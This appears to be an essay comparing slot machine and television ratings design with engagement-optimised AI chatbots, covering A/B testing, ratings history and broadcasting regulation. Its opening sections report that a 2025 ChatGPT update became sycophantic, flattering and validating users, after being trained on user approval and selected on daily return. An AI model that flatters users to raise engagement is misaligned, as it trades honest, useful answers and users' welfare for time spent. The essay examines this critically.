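# What slot machine and broadcast ratings design predict about AI built to hold attention

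## Engagement optimisation and how to judge a rule against it

Engagement is the measured use of a product, such as minutes watched, spins played, messages sent or days on which a user comes back. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a product's features to raise one of these measures. Two industries did this for decades before chatbots were sold. American television networks sold advertising based on audience counts, and casinos and machine makers designed slot machines around how long and how fast people played. Both industries left a long record of how their products developed and how governments responded. Companies that run generative AI, which is software that writes, speaks or draws in reply to a user, now also measure use and adjust their products to it. Given the features that television and slot machines developed, what features should we expect in AI products optimised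 for the same purpose?

The design of slot machines and broadcast ratings can predict something about AI built to hold attention only if all three share more than a wish to make money, which every business has. They also share a procedure.

### The selection loop

A firm picks a measure of use that is closely tied to its revenue. It tries many different designs, keeps and copies the ones that score high, drops the rest, and starts again from the survivors. Nobody involved needs to know why a design does well. The process resembles natural selection, as people in the trade have noticed. In *Addiction by Design*, an anthropologist's study of machine gambling in Las Vegas, Schüll (2012) quotes a casino floor manager who remarked "Survival of the fittest" as workers carried out card tables and rolled in slot machines.

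Casinos measure slot machine performance by win per unit per day, which is the money players stake, less the prizes, divided by the number of machines and the number of days. Manufacturers supply variation through games with different themes, stakes and odds, and casinos select among them. According to *How Tribal Casinos Decide What Goes on the Slot Floor*, a trade explainer from Tribal Gaming, a game well below the house average for several months is a candidate for conversion, and the casino may extend one well above it to the next bank of machines.

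Television networks judge a programme by its rating, the percentage of all television households tuned to it, because advertisers pay for audiences. Variation came from new proposals each year. According to *All Hits Are Flukes* (Bielby and Bielby, 1994), the four American networks looked at thousands of concepts, bought about 600 scripts, and for 1991 commissioned 112 pilots (sample episodes), of which 38 reached the schedule. Series with small audiences lost money and went off the air, while producers imitated the successes. For example, several programmes resembling the comedy *Friends* appeared the season after it became a surprise hit, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Pilot Programs*.

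*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Engineers built many versions of an update, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to samples of users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI released it. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article.

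The link to broadcasting is fairly literal here. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time. Until then, success had meant impressive demonstrations from the company's researchers, such as the image generator DALL-E.

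The three loops differ a good deal in how quickly and accurately they select what holds attention. A network executive chose a series months before any ratings came in, and Jeff Sagansky, then president of CBS Entertainment, said that "all hits are flukes", the phrase Bielby and Bielby used as their title. Slot managers get numbers daily, but a mediocre game by the entrance can outperform a good one at the back, so they have to rotate games through positions before judging them. A chatbot company can assign users to versions at random and compare the versions directly. If these loops produced the familiar features of slot machines and television, the chatbot loop should shape its product faster, though speed alone doesn't determine what features will result.

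### How developers train and test a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a base model that writes fluently but is not yet a good assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates each one, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely.

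People cannot rate every response in a training run, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict a score. The score can represent anything developers have enough data on, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a reader would prefer it to another, or whether the user will reply. Chai, a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character), tried roughly the last of these in 2023. OpenAI combines several signals, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. For the April 2025 update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had until then limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

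Once there is a candidate, the developer runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives random groups of users different versions and compares what they do. The method is older than chatbots, and *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes its use at Microsoft, where each test has an "overall evaluation criterion", the measure used to pick the winning version. For a property-search box on one Microsoft site, that measure was revenue per user; the team tried six designs, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10%. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, which largely explains why firms trust test results over their own staff's judgement. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on such experiments, reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing alone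 runs more than 10,000 a year.

A common criterion is retention, the share of users still active a set number of days after first use. A two-week test cannot show who will still be active in six months, which pushes firms towards quicker substitutes such as clicks, ratings of single answers or next-day return.

So engagement can shape a chatbot in two ways. It can be part of the reward during training, where it affects the wording of individual responses, or it can determine which finished version the company ships. Slot machines and television series were only selected in the second way. Both applied to HH, since its training rewarded user approval and its A/B test measured whether users came back each day.

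### Features that nobody designed

A product may have a feature because someone wanted its effect, or only because a version that happened to include it scored well. Bing offers a clear example of the second case, because the feature was a bug. A fault in one experiment gave users very poor search results, and queries per user rose by more than 10% while revenue per user rose by more than 30%. If Bing had chosen what to ship by those two metrics, it would have shipped a broken search engine that no one had set out to build. Kohavi (2016) wrote in the slides for a later talk that experiments "tell you which variant won, not why." In the Bing case, Kohavi and colleagues worked out afterwards that people searched again when they could not find what they wanted, and that the advertisements looked relatively better next to bad results.

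The slot machine industry offers a version of the same thought as a defence. Schüll quotes Connie Jones, director of responsible gambling at the manufacturer IGT: "our game designers don't even think about addiction". Jones said they thought about beating rival manufacturers and about revenue. This may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because selecting designs by revenue can produce habit-forming machines without anyone thinking about addiction. But industry panels also openly discussed how to get people to play longer and faster, so some of what ended up in the machines was put there on purpose.

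Flattery in ChatGPT was at first selected rather than intended. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model), attributed it to side effects of qualities the company did want, such as supportiveness. But the distinction becomes less clear once somebody notices the effect. Before the version called HH launched, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI launched it anyway because its test results were good. After that warning, it is hard to describe the flattery as something that simply happened to the company.

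The distinction between designed and selected features matters for prediction. A designed feature reaches a new industry only if someone there copies or reinvents it, while a selected one can appear in a firm where nobody has studied slot machines. The distinction also matters for rules, because a law that forbids features *intended* to create dependence does little to restrict features nobody intended.

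### When use and benefit come apart

None of this would be a problem if more use meant more benefit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why it might not, even for a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of crisps. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, which would have been fine with salad, but the guest was hoping someone would take the crisps away.

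Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a considered one, and treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item in a stream, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*; once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the user moves on to the next without deciding to. A wanted item is worth *v* on average, and for every item the user gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. An average session therefore contains 1/(1−*q*) wanted items and *p*/(1−*p*) unwanted ones.

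Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.9, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1. With *p* at zero, the user sees 10 items on average and gains 10 units. Raising *p* to 0.9 lengthens the session to 19 items but cuts the gain to 1. At 0.95, a session would run to 29 items and leave the user 9 units worse off. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and because it foresees this loss, it stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. If the platform had instead left *p* at zero and raised *q* to 0.95, by offering things people wanted more of, sessions would average 20 items and the user would gain 20 units. A platform that measured only session length would see little difference between this and raising *p* to 0.9, which leaves the user with a gain of only 1.

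The opposing view is that people mostly return to what serves them. In this model, longer sessions do mean happier users if the impulsive self plays no part. Return visits are also better evidence than time spent, because the considered self decides whether to come back. Kohavi and colleagues drew the same lesson from the Bing bug and made sessions per user a key part of their criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come more often. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) applies this view to chatbots. It denies that the company aims to hold attention, says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness. Evidence from social media and similar services gives this some support. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found at least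 one survey-based measure of what users valued that correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such link, however, and the paper identifies no clear public evidence on the point.

Return visits are not a safe measure either. HH won its A/B test partly on daily return. In fairness to the opposing view, vocal users complained about the flattery as soon as everyone had it. Slot machines are the harder case. In Schüll's book, a manager at one Las Vegas venue said that local players were there "five to seven days a week", and a regular named Mollie, who had spent whole paychecks in two-day binges, explained that she played to keep playing, not to win. For someone like her, impulse governs the trip to the casino as well as the hours inside it. Return is probably decent evidence of benefit for ordinary users but poor evidence for the heaviest ones. Companies face commercial pressure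 to increase use before that difference is clear. Two months after OpenAI's statement, Turley sent staff a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Four tests for a rule

If people can use a product more without benefiting more, a rule that reduces use does not necessarily help them. It may cut the use that was good for them. Judging a rule requires four tests, which a cap on the stake per spin of a slot machine can illustrate.

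1. Firms complied. The machines in the venues really do refuse stakes above the cap.
2. Behaviour changed. Players lose less per hour, or play for less time, than they would have done without the cap.
3. Harm fell. Fewer people end up in debt, in treatment or in the other kinds of trouble that prompted the rule.
4. Displacement did not cancel the gain. Displacement is the movement of restricted activity to another product or supplier, such as an online casino with no cap. Some movement is to be expected; what counts is the harm left over once it is included.

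Evidence gets scarcer down the list. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon, but harm develops slowly and has many causes, and measuring it requires a comparison with people or places the rule did not affect. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* (McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 studies of gambling safeguards and found that 94% measured how much people gambled, while 73% measured gambling problems or loosely related traits such as impulsivity. Half of the studies had 136 participants or fewer. The review found some signs of publication bias and no unambiguous evidence that any safeguard worked, although breaks within a session looked promising.

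Rules also differ in whether they depend on the user to act. A design rule, such as a maximum stake, changes the product for every user. A user tool, such as a warning or an optional spending limit, protects only if the user or a parent acts on it. McAuliffe and colleagues draw a similar line by comparing airbags, which work whatever the driver does, with seat belts, which have to be fastened. However, they class many pop-up messages as part of the machine's structure because the player cannot switch them off. For the four tests, these messages count as user tools, because they do nothing for a player who dismisses them, and a firm can comply fully without anyone's behaviour changing.

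The break reminder that OpenAI introduced in August 2025 belongs in the same class. After a long session, OpenAI asks users in a pop-up box whether this is a good time for a break, and one of the box's two buttons reads "Keep chatting". The reminder may help some people, and the others can dismiss it with one click. McAuliffe and colleagues warn that tools which look promising but do not work can give an industry moral cover against stronger measures.

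## Broadcast ratings and the programmes they favoured, 1930s to 1990s

A radio station cannot directly count its listeners the way a theatre can count tickets or a newspaper can count copies. American radio depended on advertising, and advertisers wanted to know how large an audience they were paying for. Broadcasters therefore needed to measure their audiences long before they had a good way to do it.

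### How firms counted an audience

Archibald Crossley, a market researcher, started the first regular national radio ratings in 1930. His interviewers telephoned homes and asked what people had listened to the day before, so a programme's score depended partly on how memorable it was. C. E. Hooper's firm, which entered the business in 1934, asked people what they were listening to when the telephone rang, so its ratings didn't depend on memory. Neither service could reach a home without a telephone, and most American homes had none in the 1930s.

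Arthur C. Nielsen's company bought the rights to the Audimeter in 1936, and used it for a national radio service from 1942 and a television service from 1950. The device was attached to a radio or television and recorded on a moving strip of paper or film when the set was on and where it was tuned. This avoided errors from people forgetting or exaggerating, but it measured the set rather than the person, so a television left on in an empty room counted as a home watching.

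To find out who was watching, Nielsen asked other households to keep diaries. The diaries gave advertisers the age and sex of viewers, but they again relied on memory. They were also cheap enough for local stations. Nielsen collected them nationwide in only four months of the year (November, February, May and July), known as the sweeps.

In 1987 Nielsen moved its national service to the people meter, a box with a button for each member of the household. The box flashed if the set was on and nobody had pressed a button. Advertisers could now buy access to particular kinds of viewer by the day, but this depended on families continuing to press the buttons.

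### What a rating point was worth

Suppose the measuring firm has a sample of 1,000 homes. At nine in the evening, 600 of them have a television on, and 200 of those are tuned to a comedy. The comedy's rating is 20, because 20 percent of all the sampled homes are watching it. Its share is 33, because 33 percent of the homes with a television on are watching it. The rating measures the audience the network has to sell, while the share measures how the comedy did against the other programmes on at that hour.

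The sample covers only a small part of the country, so the rating has a sampling error. For a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* homes, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a rating of 20 (*p* = 0.20) from 1,000 homes, that is about 2.5 points, so the true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 17.5 to 22.5. If a competing programme at the same hour has a rating of 19, the margin on the one-point gap between them is even larger, at nearly 4 points. Reducing the margin on a single rating to half a point would take about 25,000 homes.

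Even so, advertising revenue depended on single rating points. *The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005), an economics survey, puts the price of a 30-second prime-time commercial at about 2 cents per household reached. In a country with 100 million television households, one rating point is a million homes, or $20,000 per commercial. A weekly one-hour programme with 20 such commercials, running for 22 weeks, would gain or lose $8.8 million a year on a difference that the sample could not reliably detect. Averaging over a season helped, but less than it would have with a new sample each week, because many of the same homes stayed in the sample.

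So ratings partly selected for luck, even when they appeared to select better programmes. This doesn't seem to have made the industry rely on them less. A review in The New York Review of Books of the journalist Les Brown's book on the industry described a "near total subjugation to 'the numbers'". Congressional hearings in 1963 led to an independent audit of ratings, but auditing a sample of 1,000 homes does not make it as precise as a sample of 25,000. The trade's own teaching also accepted the measure. *Broadcast Programming* (Eastman, Head and Klein, 1981), a textbook with chapters by working programmers, judged programmes only by their ability to attract the intended audience, though it added that this did not mean quality was unimportant.

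### Why competing channels showed the same thing

Competition for ratings has a built-in bias, even with perfect measurement. The economist Peter Steiner described this bias in 1952 using a simple model. In it, each viewer watches only one type of programme, and channels that offer the same type split its viewers equally. Advertisers pay the same for every viewer, and each channel picks the type that brings it the largest audience.

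If 80 of 100 viewers want quizzes, 15 want drama and 5 want news, a single channel will show a quiz. A second channel will also show a quiz, because half of the quiz audience is 40 viewers and drama would attract only 15. The third, fourth and fifth channels will do the same. The sixth will show drama, because a quiz would attract only about 13 viewers (80/6).

| Competing channels | What they show | Audience of each channel | Viewers with nothing to watch |
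|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 quiz | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 quizzes | about 27 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 quizzes | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 5 quizzes, 1 drama | 16 for each quiz, 15 for the drama | 5 |
| 20 | 16 quizzes, 3 dramas, 1 news | 5 | 0 |

Viewers who want news cannot count on getting a news programme until there are 20 channels. The review of Brown's book made the same point less formally, with the guess that if thirty-six channels were showing soap operas, at least one would try ballet.

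A monopolist would serve these viewers better. A company that owned all three channels would gain nothing by drawing quiz viewers away from its own channels, so it would show one programme of each type and reach all 100 viewers, compared with 80 for three competitors. For most of the period the United States had three national networks.

Jack Beebe, another economist, argued that this result depended on an implausible assumption that viewers watch nothing if they cannot have their favourite type of programme. In *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (1977), he allowed for second choices and found counterexamples to Steiner's result. Anderson, Kind and Schjelderup (2006), in *Broadcasting, advertising finance and the rationale for public broadcasting*, give a simple one. A third of viewers like sport best, a third news and a third documentaries, but all of them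 will accept a game show. Two competing channels both show game shows and get half the audience each, since a channel that switched to sport would drop to a third, and so no viewer gets their first choice. A monopolist would have even less reason to offer anything else, because one game show already reaches everybody.

Enough competition can break this pattern. If four channels show game shows, each has a quarter of the audience, and the first to switch to sport gets a third. More competitors therefore give people more of what they like best under Beebe's assumptions, while a monopoly may serve them better under Steiner's. In both models, a small number of competing channels serves minority tastes poorly.

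Advertisers also value some viewers more than others, and diaries and people meters let networks act on the difference. In another example from Anderson and colleagues, 51% of viewers are in their twenties and like situation comedies, 49% are older and like nature programmes, and advertisers pay three times as much for a young viewer. Three channels would all show comedies, because each channel's 17% share of viewers would bring in slightly more money than the entire older audience.

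American television behaved somewhat like this. The federal regulator had forced NBC to sell one of its two radio networks, partly in the hope of more varied programming. That network became ABC, which did well in the late 1950s with filmed series from Hollywood, and the other two networks followed it. When cable television added channels in the 1980s, some were devoted entirely to news, sport or music. That fits the table above, although cable also charged subscriptions, which let a channel survive on a small audience that cared a lot.

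Ratings don't measure how much people care about a programme. A viewer who has waited all week for it counts the same as one who failed to turn it off. In both models, a channel must also send the same programme to everyone at once, a limit that does not apply to software that answers each user separately.

### The least objectionable programme

Paul Klein, who ran audience research at NBC in the 1960s, argued in a 1971 article for TV Guide that people decide to watch television first and look for a programme afterwards. The number of sets in use at a given hour hardly changed with what was on. Viewers flipped through the channels and stopped at whatever bothered them least, which Klein called the "least objectionable program".

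This describes Beebe's game show from the viewer's perspective. *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice*, a critique of American broadcasting regulation, connects the two ideas. People's first choices differ a great deal and their second choices much less, so a network that wants the largest audience aims at the second choices. A producer therefore has less reason to add something a few people will love than to remove anything that might make someone change the channel. On this view, difficult plots and unfamiliar settings are risky.

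### Keeping the set on one channel

If people turn on the television and then stay on the same channel, the easiest viewers to get are those already watching it. Schedulers called the preceding programme the lead-in, and placed new or weak series after a hit, or between two hits, to give them viewers they would not have attracted on their own.

The best evidence on how well a popular show passes its audience to the next programme comes from after the network era. In 2019 a legal ruling forced a Spanish channel to stop showing *Pasapalabra*, a popular game show that ran directly before its main news. *Lazily Informed*, a study of the cancellation, estimates that the news lost about 28% of its audience. The channel did not choose to drop the show, so the fall is unlikely to reflect a wider change of plan. Many of the bulletin's viewers had stayed on after the game show rather than choosing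 to watch the news.

Viewers can change channels by pressing one button, so inertia on this scale is surprising. Fabrizio Perretti and Constança Esteves-Sorenson found strong inertia in Italy, where channels rarely advertised the next programme during the current one, so such advertising is unlikely to be the full explanation. According to Todesco's *The Remote Control Makes You Lazy and Channels Rich*, an article from Perretti's university, they estimated that inertia was worth 20–40% of the channels' profits. The estimate compares the channels' actual schedules with schedules that ignored inertia.

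Viewers are most likely to change channels when a programme ends, and by the early 1990s most American viewers had a remote control within reach. The networks responded by shortening or removing the commercials between programmes, running closing credits beside new material and starting the next story before its titles. NBC, CBS, ABC and Fox all did more of this in the 1993–94 season than in the one before. *Accelerating the flow*, which examined 240 transitions between prime-time programmes, found only a modest effect on how many viewers stayed, and only with new autumn schedules, not familiar spring ones. The way a programme ended made a difference, but openings had become so similar across the networks that there was little variation to compare. A technique loses most of its competitive advantage when every competitor adopts it, but it remains in use.

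Cliffhangers served the same purpose over longer gaps. Writers stopped scenes at an unresolved moment before each commercial break, and ended episodes or seasons of serials the same way. In March 1980 the CBS serial *Dallas* ended its season with an unknown attacker shooting its villain, J. R. Ewing. The episode that revealed the attacker, on November 21, had a rating of 53.3 and a share of 76, which means that about 70% of television households had a set on and about three-quarters of those were watching *Dallas*. In the 1950s, some quiz producers had rigged their contests to create similar suspense.

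That episode also ran in a sweeps month. Local stations used their sweeps ratings to set advertising prices for the following months, so the networks saved films, celebrity guests, and characters' weddings and deaths for those weeks, and local news programmes saved their most alarming investigations. Viewers wanted these no more in November, a sweeps month, than in October, so the timing came from the ratings schedule.

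### Editing and the orienting response

Some television techniques drew attention within seconds by triggering the orienting response, the automatic turning of attention towards anything sudden or new, which Ivan Pavlov described in 1927. *Television Addiction* (Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi, 2002) reviews research on this effect. In 1986 Byron Reeves, Esther Thorson and colleagues began recording viewers' brain waves and concluded that cuts, zooms, pans and sudden noises could all trigger the response, whatever the programme was about. Annie Lang's group found that the heart slows for four to six seconds after such an event. Advertisements, action sequences and music videos often contain one every second, so the response never has time to end.

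Viewers can pay this kind of attention without taking anything in. In one of Lang's studies, viewers recognised more of a programme afterwards when it had more changes of camera angle within a scene. Changes to a new scene also helped, but only up to about 10 in two minutes, after which recognition fell sharply. An editor working for ratings has no reason to stop at 10 if people are still looking at the screen.

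*Sesame Street*, which began in 1969, had a purpose beyond holding attention. The Children's Television Workshop made it to teach letters, numbers and other basics to preschool children, but did not expect them to sit through a lesson out of duty. Its head of research, Edward Palmer, developed what became known as the distractor test. A child watched a trial segment on a television while a projector beside it showed a new slide every seven or eight seconds. An observer recorded whether the child was looking at the television or the slides. Producers could then plot the child's attention through the segment and see where they had lost it.

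Advisers to Sesame Street had recommended keeping the puppets away from the human actors, so as not to confuse children about what was real. In trials before the launch, children's attention dropped whenever the programme returned to the street scenes, which had adults but no puppets. The producers therefore ignored the advice and put Big Bird and Oscar the Grouch on the street.

This was engagement optimisation, and more precise than anything the commercial networks were doing at the time. But the Workshop also had a curriculum and tested whether children learned from it. A segment had to hold children's attention for them to learn anything, but it also had to teach them something. The techniques came largely from commercial television, including the short, repeated spots used to sell breakfast cereal. Commercial television did not adopt the Workshop's use of them for teaching, at least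 in the early years. The review of Brown's book remarked that nobody there had imitated *Sesame Street*.

### Whether people valued what they watched

None of this proves that viewers were worse off. People who settled for the least objectionable programme may have been tired and got the undemanding evening they wanted. Several kinds of evidence suggest that they watched too much, but none of it is conclusive.

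In Gallup polls in 1992 and 1999, two in five American adults and seven in ten teenagers said they spent too much time watching television. People also rated television lower as a pastime than they rated the viewing they had just done. *Does watching TV make us happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2006) collects the American figures. Asked in 1975 how much they enjoyed television in general, on a scale from 0 to 10, people gave it 5.9, against an average of 6.8 for all activities. In 1985, when people rated activities as part of a study of how they spent their time, television scored 7.8 against an average of 7. This gap looks like the split between an impulsive and a considered self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. It may also reflect television's poor reputation, since it is more embarrassing to admit to loving television in general than to having liked last night's film.

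Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi tried to avoid the effects of memory and reputation by asking people while they watched. For a week, participants carried a beeper that went off at random six to eight times a day, and each time they wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. Television relaxed people within moments. The relaxation ended when they turned it off, but they still felt passive and less alert. The longer people had been watching, the less satisfaction they reported. Those who usually watched more than four hours a day enjoyed it less than those who watched under two. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi compare this to a tranquilliser that wears off quickly, in that people put off stopping because they feel worse as soon as they do.

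Declining satisfaction does not by itself show a mistake, though, because the beeper reports cannot show how people would have felt doing something else. It is also unclear whether viewing lowers people's mood or low mood leads them to watch. In another beeper study, Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi found that people were in lower moods before an evening of heavy viewing than before a light one, and in a later article they accept that boredom and loneliness generally lead to television rather than the reverse.

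Experiments in which families gave up television for a week or a month come closer to testing the alternative. Many families didn't finish. Charles Winick reviewed these studies and reported that the first three or four days were the worst, with boredom, irritation and quarrels, and that people commonly began to adapt in the second week. But nobody had systematically counted how common these symptoms were, and losing any long habit is unpleasant. *Television Addiction Scale*, which describes a questionnaire on the subject, notes that there was much more discussion of television addiction than sound evidence for it.

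Frey and colleagues used a much larger sample, the European Social Survey of 2002–03, in which 42,021 people in 22 countries reported how much television they watched on an average weekday and how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10. Average satisfaction was 7.0. After allowing for income, age, marital status, employment, education and country, people who watched more than two and a half hours were 0.18 points less satisfied than people who watched less than half an hour. People who watched an amount in between were about 0.10 points less satisfied than the lightest viewers. For comparison, single people who had never married were 0.53 points less satisfied than married people.

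That difference is small, and it may arise because unhappy people watch more television. Frey and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a pattern that reverse causation would not easily explain. If the harm comes from wasted time, it should be greatest for people who could have used the time well. Among workers who controlled their own hours, those who watched half an hour or more were 0.33 to 0.38 points less satisfied than the lightest viewers. Among workers with little control over their hours, the differences were between 0.04 and 0.14 points and could have been due to chance. Frey and colleagues find it hard to see why unhappiness would lead only workers who control their hours to watch more television.

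The test is clever but leaves room for doubt. A busy lawyer who watches three hours every weekday is unusual, and the reason might be an illness or a failing marriage. A more serious problem is that the gap for people with flexible hours was almost the same at one hour as at three, when it should have grown if each wasted hour did damage. The result may reflect the kind of busy person who barely watches television more than the effect of television on everyone else.

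*Attracted but Unsatisfied* describes a laboratory experiment that could test cause and effect. People chose freely among three programmes, one of which contained a violent verbal conflict for some viewers and a calm debate for the others. People watched more of that programme when it contained the conflict, but were less satisfied with it and with the whole session. The gap between how much they watched and how much they wanted to watch was also larger. The experiment shows that a change in content can raise viewing while lowering satisfaction, though a single laboratory session cannot show the effects of watching such programmes for years.

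### The objection that popularity reflects taste

Many economists distrust questionnaires about what people want. They consider people's choices better evidence than their answers, a view known as revealed preference. Lind (1996), in *High brow, low retention*, applied this view to British television. Broadcasters and critics had long claimed that serious programmes drew smaller audiences who got more out of them. Lind suspected that viewers were giving the answers they thought they ought to give, and proposed checking how much of each programme its viewers watched.

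The figures came from the company that measured British audiences, and covered a few programmes over three weeks. *Surprise Surprise*, a light entertainment show, reached 12% of the audience, and about half of its viewers saw at least 40 minutes of the hour. *Karaoke*, a drama by the admired playwright Dennis Potter, and the arts programme *The South Bank Show* averaged 7%. Fewer than a fifth of *Karaoke*'s viewers saw at least 40 of its 50 minutes. The share was over a third for a *South Bank Show* edition on Marlene Dietrich and less than a fifth for one about *Karaoke*. Lind concluded that people watched popular programmes most intently.

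The test was a little unfair to *Karaoke*, since 40 minutes is two-thirds of an hour-long show but four-fifths of a 50-minute one. A more serious problem is that how long someone stays is itself a measure of use, and the people in the laboratory also stayed longer with the shouting match. But Lind's suspicion also applies to the laboratory experiment, since people may have been reluctant to admit on a questionnaire that they enjoyed watching strangers shout.

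Barwise, Ehrenberg and Goodhardt (1979), in *Audience appreciation and audience size*, offer a way to reconcile some of this. They divided programmes into information and entertainment. Information programmes had smaller audiences and higher appreciation scores, as the broadcasters said, but within each type, programmes with larger audiences tended to score slightly higher. Their explanation is that a demanding programme has to be more rewarding before people will watch it, so its viewers are the people who like it most. If that is right, ratings were a weak but valid guide for choosing between two comedies, and a misleading one for choosing between a comedy and a documentary.

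### The BBC's appreciation scores

The scores in that comparison came from a British tradition of asking viewers what they thought as well as counting them. The BBC, which was funded by a licence fee and had no advertisers to satisfy, took up audience research late and with some suspicion. *The good servant* (Nicholas, 2006), a history of the BBC's early listener research, quotes a January 1936 memorandum in which Sir Stephen Tallents, a senior BBC official, asked for controls so that research "never developed from a servant into a master".

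The BBC surveyed its television viewers almost from the start. In the summer of 1939, when it had at most 25,000 of them, it sent questionnaires to 4,806 who had asked for one, and 85% replied, according to Terra Media's *Early BBC TV audience research*. *The BBC Television Audience Research Reports, 1957-1979* (Smart, 2014) describes how BBC researchers compiled up to 700 reports a year on television programmes between the 1950s and the 1980s. Each programme's result became the Appreciation Index, a score from 0 to 100 based on viewers' marks.

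The index did some of what its supporters hoped. A programme with a modest audience but a high score had a case for another series, which it would not have had on ratings alone. But the index was a poor rival to a head count. Only people who had chosen to watch a programme scored it, so a few devotees could lift its score well above that of a hit. Schedulers could learn little from comparing a drama's score with a quiz's. The BBC also generally kept the scores private, so nobody outside had a reason to compete for them. Lind, who thought little of the index, also complained about the secrecy.

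Commercial television arrived in Britain in 1955, and its advertisers wanted to know how many people were watching. Commercial broadcasters also collected appreciation data. From the 1980s the industry's joint research body, the Broadcasters' Audience Research Board, produced both audience figures and appreciation scores, but advertising prices were based only on the audience figures. The board stopped compiling appreciation scores in 2002, and the BBC went on collecting them by itself.

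## Broadcasting rules and their results, 1960 to the 2000s

In this period, Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, targeted particular practices that broadcasters used to win or sell an audience. No American rule stopped broadcasters from choosing programmes by audience size. Congress and the FCC had limited power to act because the First Amendment protects speech from government interference and the FCC cannot censor programmes. But stations have to renew their licences, so they have reason to comply with the FCC's requests even when no rule requires it.

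### The rigged quizzes

On *Twenty One*, which NBC launched in 1956, two contestants in soundproof booths answered questions worth up to 11 points each and raced to 21. If they tied, they played again for more money. Honest games could be dull because contestants often did not know the answers. According to PBS, the American public broadcaster, quiz producers at first gave popular contestants easier questions and rehearsed them for hours. When the ratings of *Twenty One* fell sharply, its producer, Dan Enright, began supplying the answers and coached contestants on details such as when to stutter. This let him arrange a run of ties between a champion, Herbert Stempel, and a more appealing challenger, Charles Van Doren, and then tell Stempel when to lose.

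Stempel later took the story to a reporter, but according to Blakemore's article on the scandal, nobody printed it because it was uncorroborated and NBC might sue. In 1958 a contestant on another quiz, *Dotto*, told the Manhattan district attorney about materials suggesting that a champion had received the answers. According to the Television Academy's *Twenty One*, nearly one hundred people lied under oath in the investigation that followed, although rigging a quiz was embarrassing but not illegal.

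In September 1960, Congress made it illegal to rig broadcast quiz shows. Anyone who secretly helps a contestant in a supposedly genuine contest, intending to deceive the audience, now risks a fine and up to a year in prison. But the law cannot have ended the rigged shows, because they were already off the air. The encyclopedia article *1950s quiz show scandals* lists their final broadcasts: *Dotto* in August 1958, *Twenty One* in October and *The $64,000 Question* in November. It also cites industry polls in which at least 87% of the public knew about the scandal. Viewers feel no suspense watching a quiz they believe is fixed, so exposure removed the commercial reason for fixing it.

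The law may still have discouraged a revival. In 2010 Fox withdrew a children's quiz, *Our Little Genius*, before its first broadcast because of concerns about what contestants had been told. The offence is also narrow enough for any producer to understand. It doesn't cover other ways of creating suspense, such as choosing contestants for their personalities or cutting to a commercial before the answer.

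### Auditing the ratings

In 1963, Oren Harris, the Arkansas congressman who had chaired the quiz show hearings, held hearings on the ratings themselves. They exposed sloppy work at several measurement firms. According to the Media Rating Council's *History of MRC*, the committee concluded that self-regulation with independent audits was better than government intervention. The industry then created and paid for the Broadcast Rating Council, which later became the Media Rating Council, to inspect and accredit the rating services.

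Weekly Television Digest (1963), a trade newsletter, reported that Harris's staff had also wanted firms to publish each rating as a range instead of a single figure. Two programmes a point apart would usually have looked tied, and networks could hardly have charged advertisers for the difference. The broadcasters' own rating council largely opposed the idea, and the trade kept using single figures.

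The audits addressed how well firms counted audiences, but the networks still tried to maximise the same count. Twenty-five years later, *Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) still listed hyping, the practice of inflating an audience for the sweeps, among the problems with ratings. No audit of a diary sample can prevent that. Better measurement might even strengthen selection for audience size, since fewer weak programmes would survive through sampling luck.

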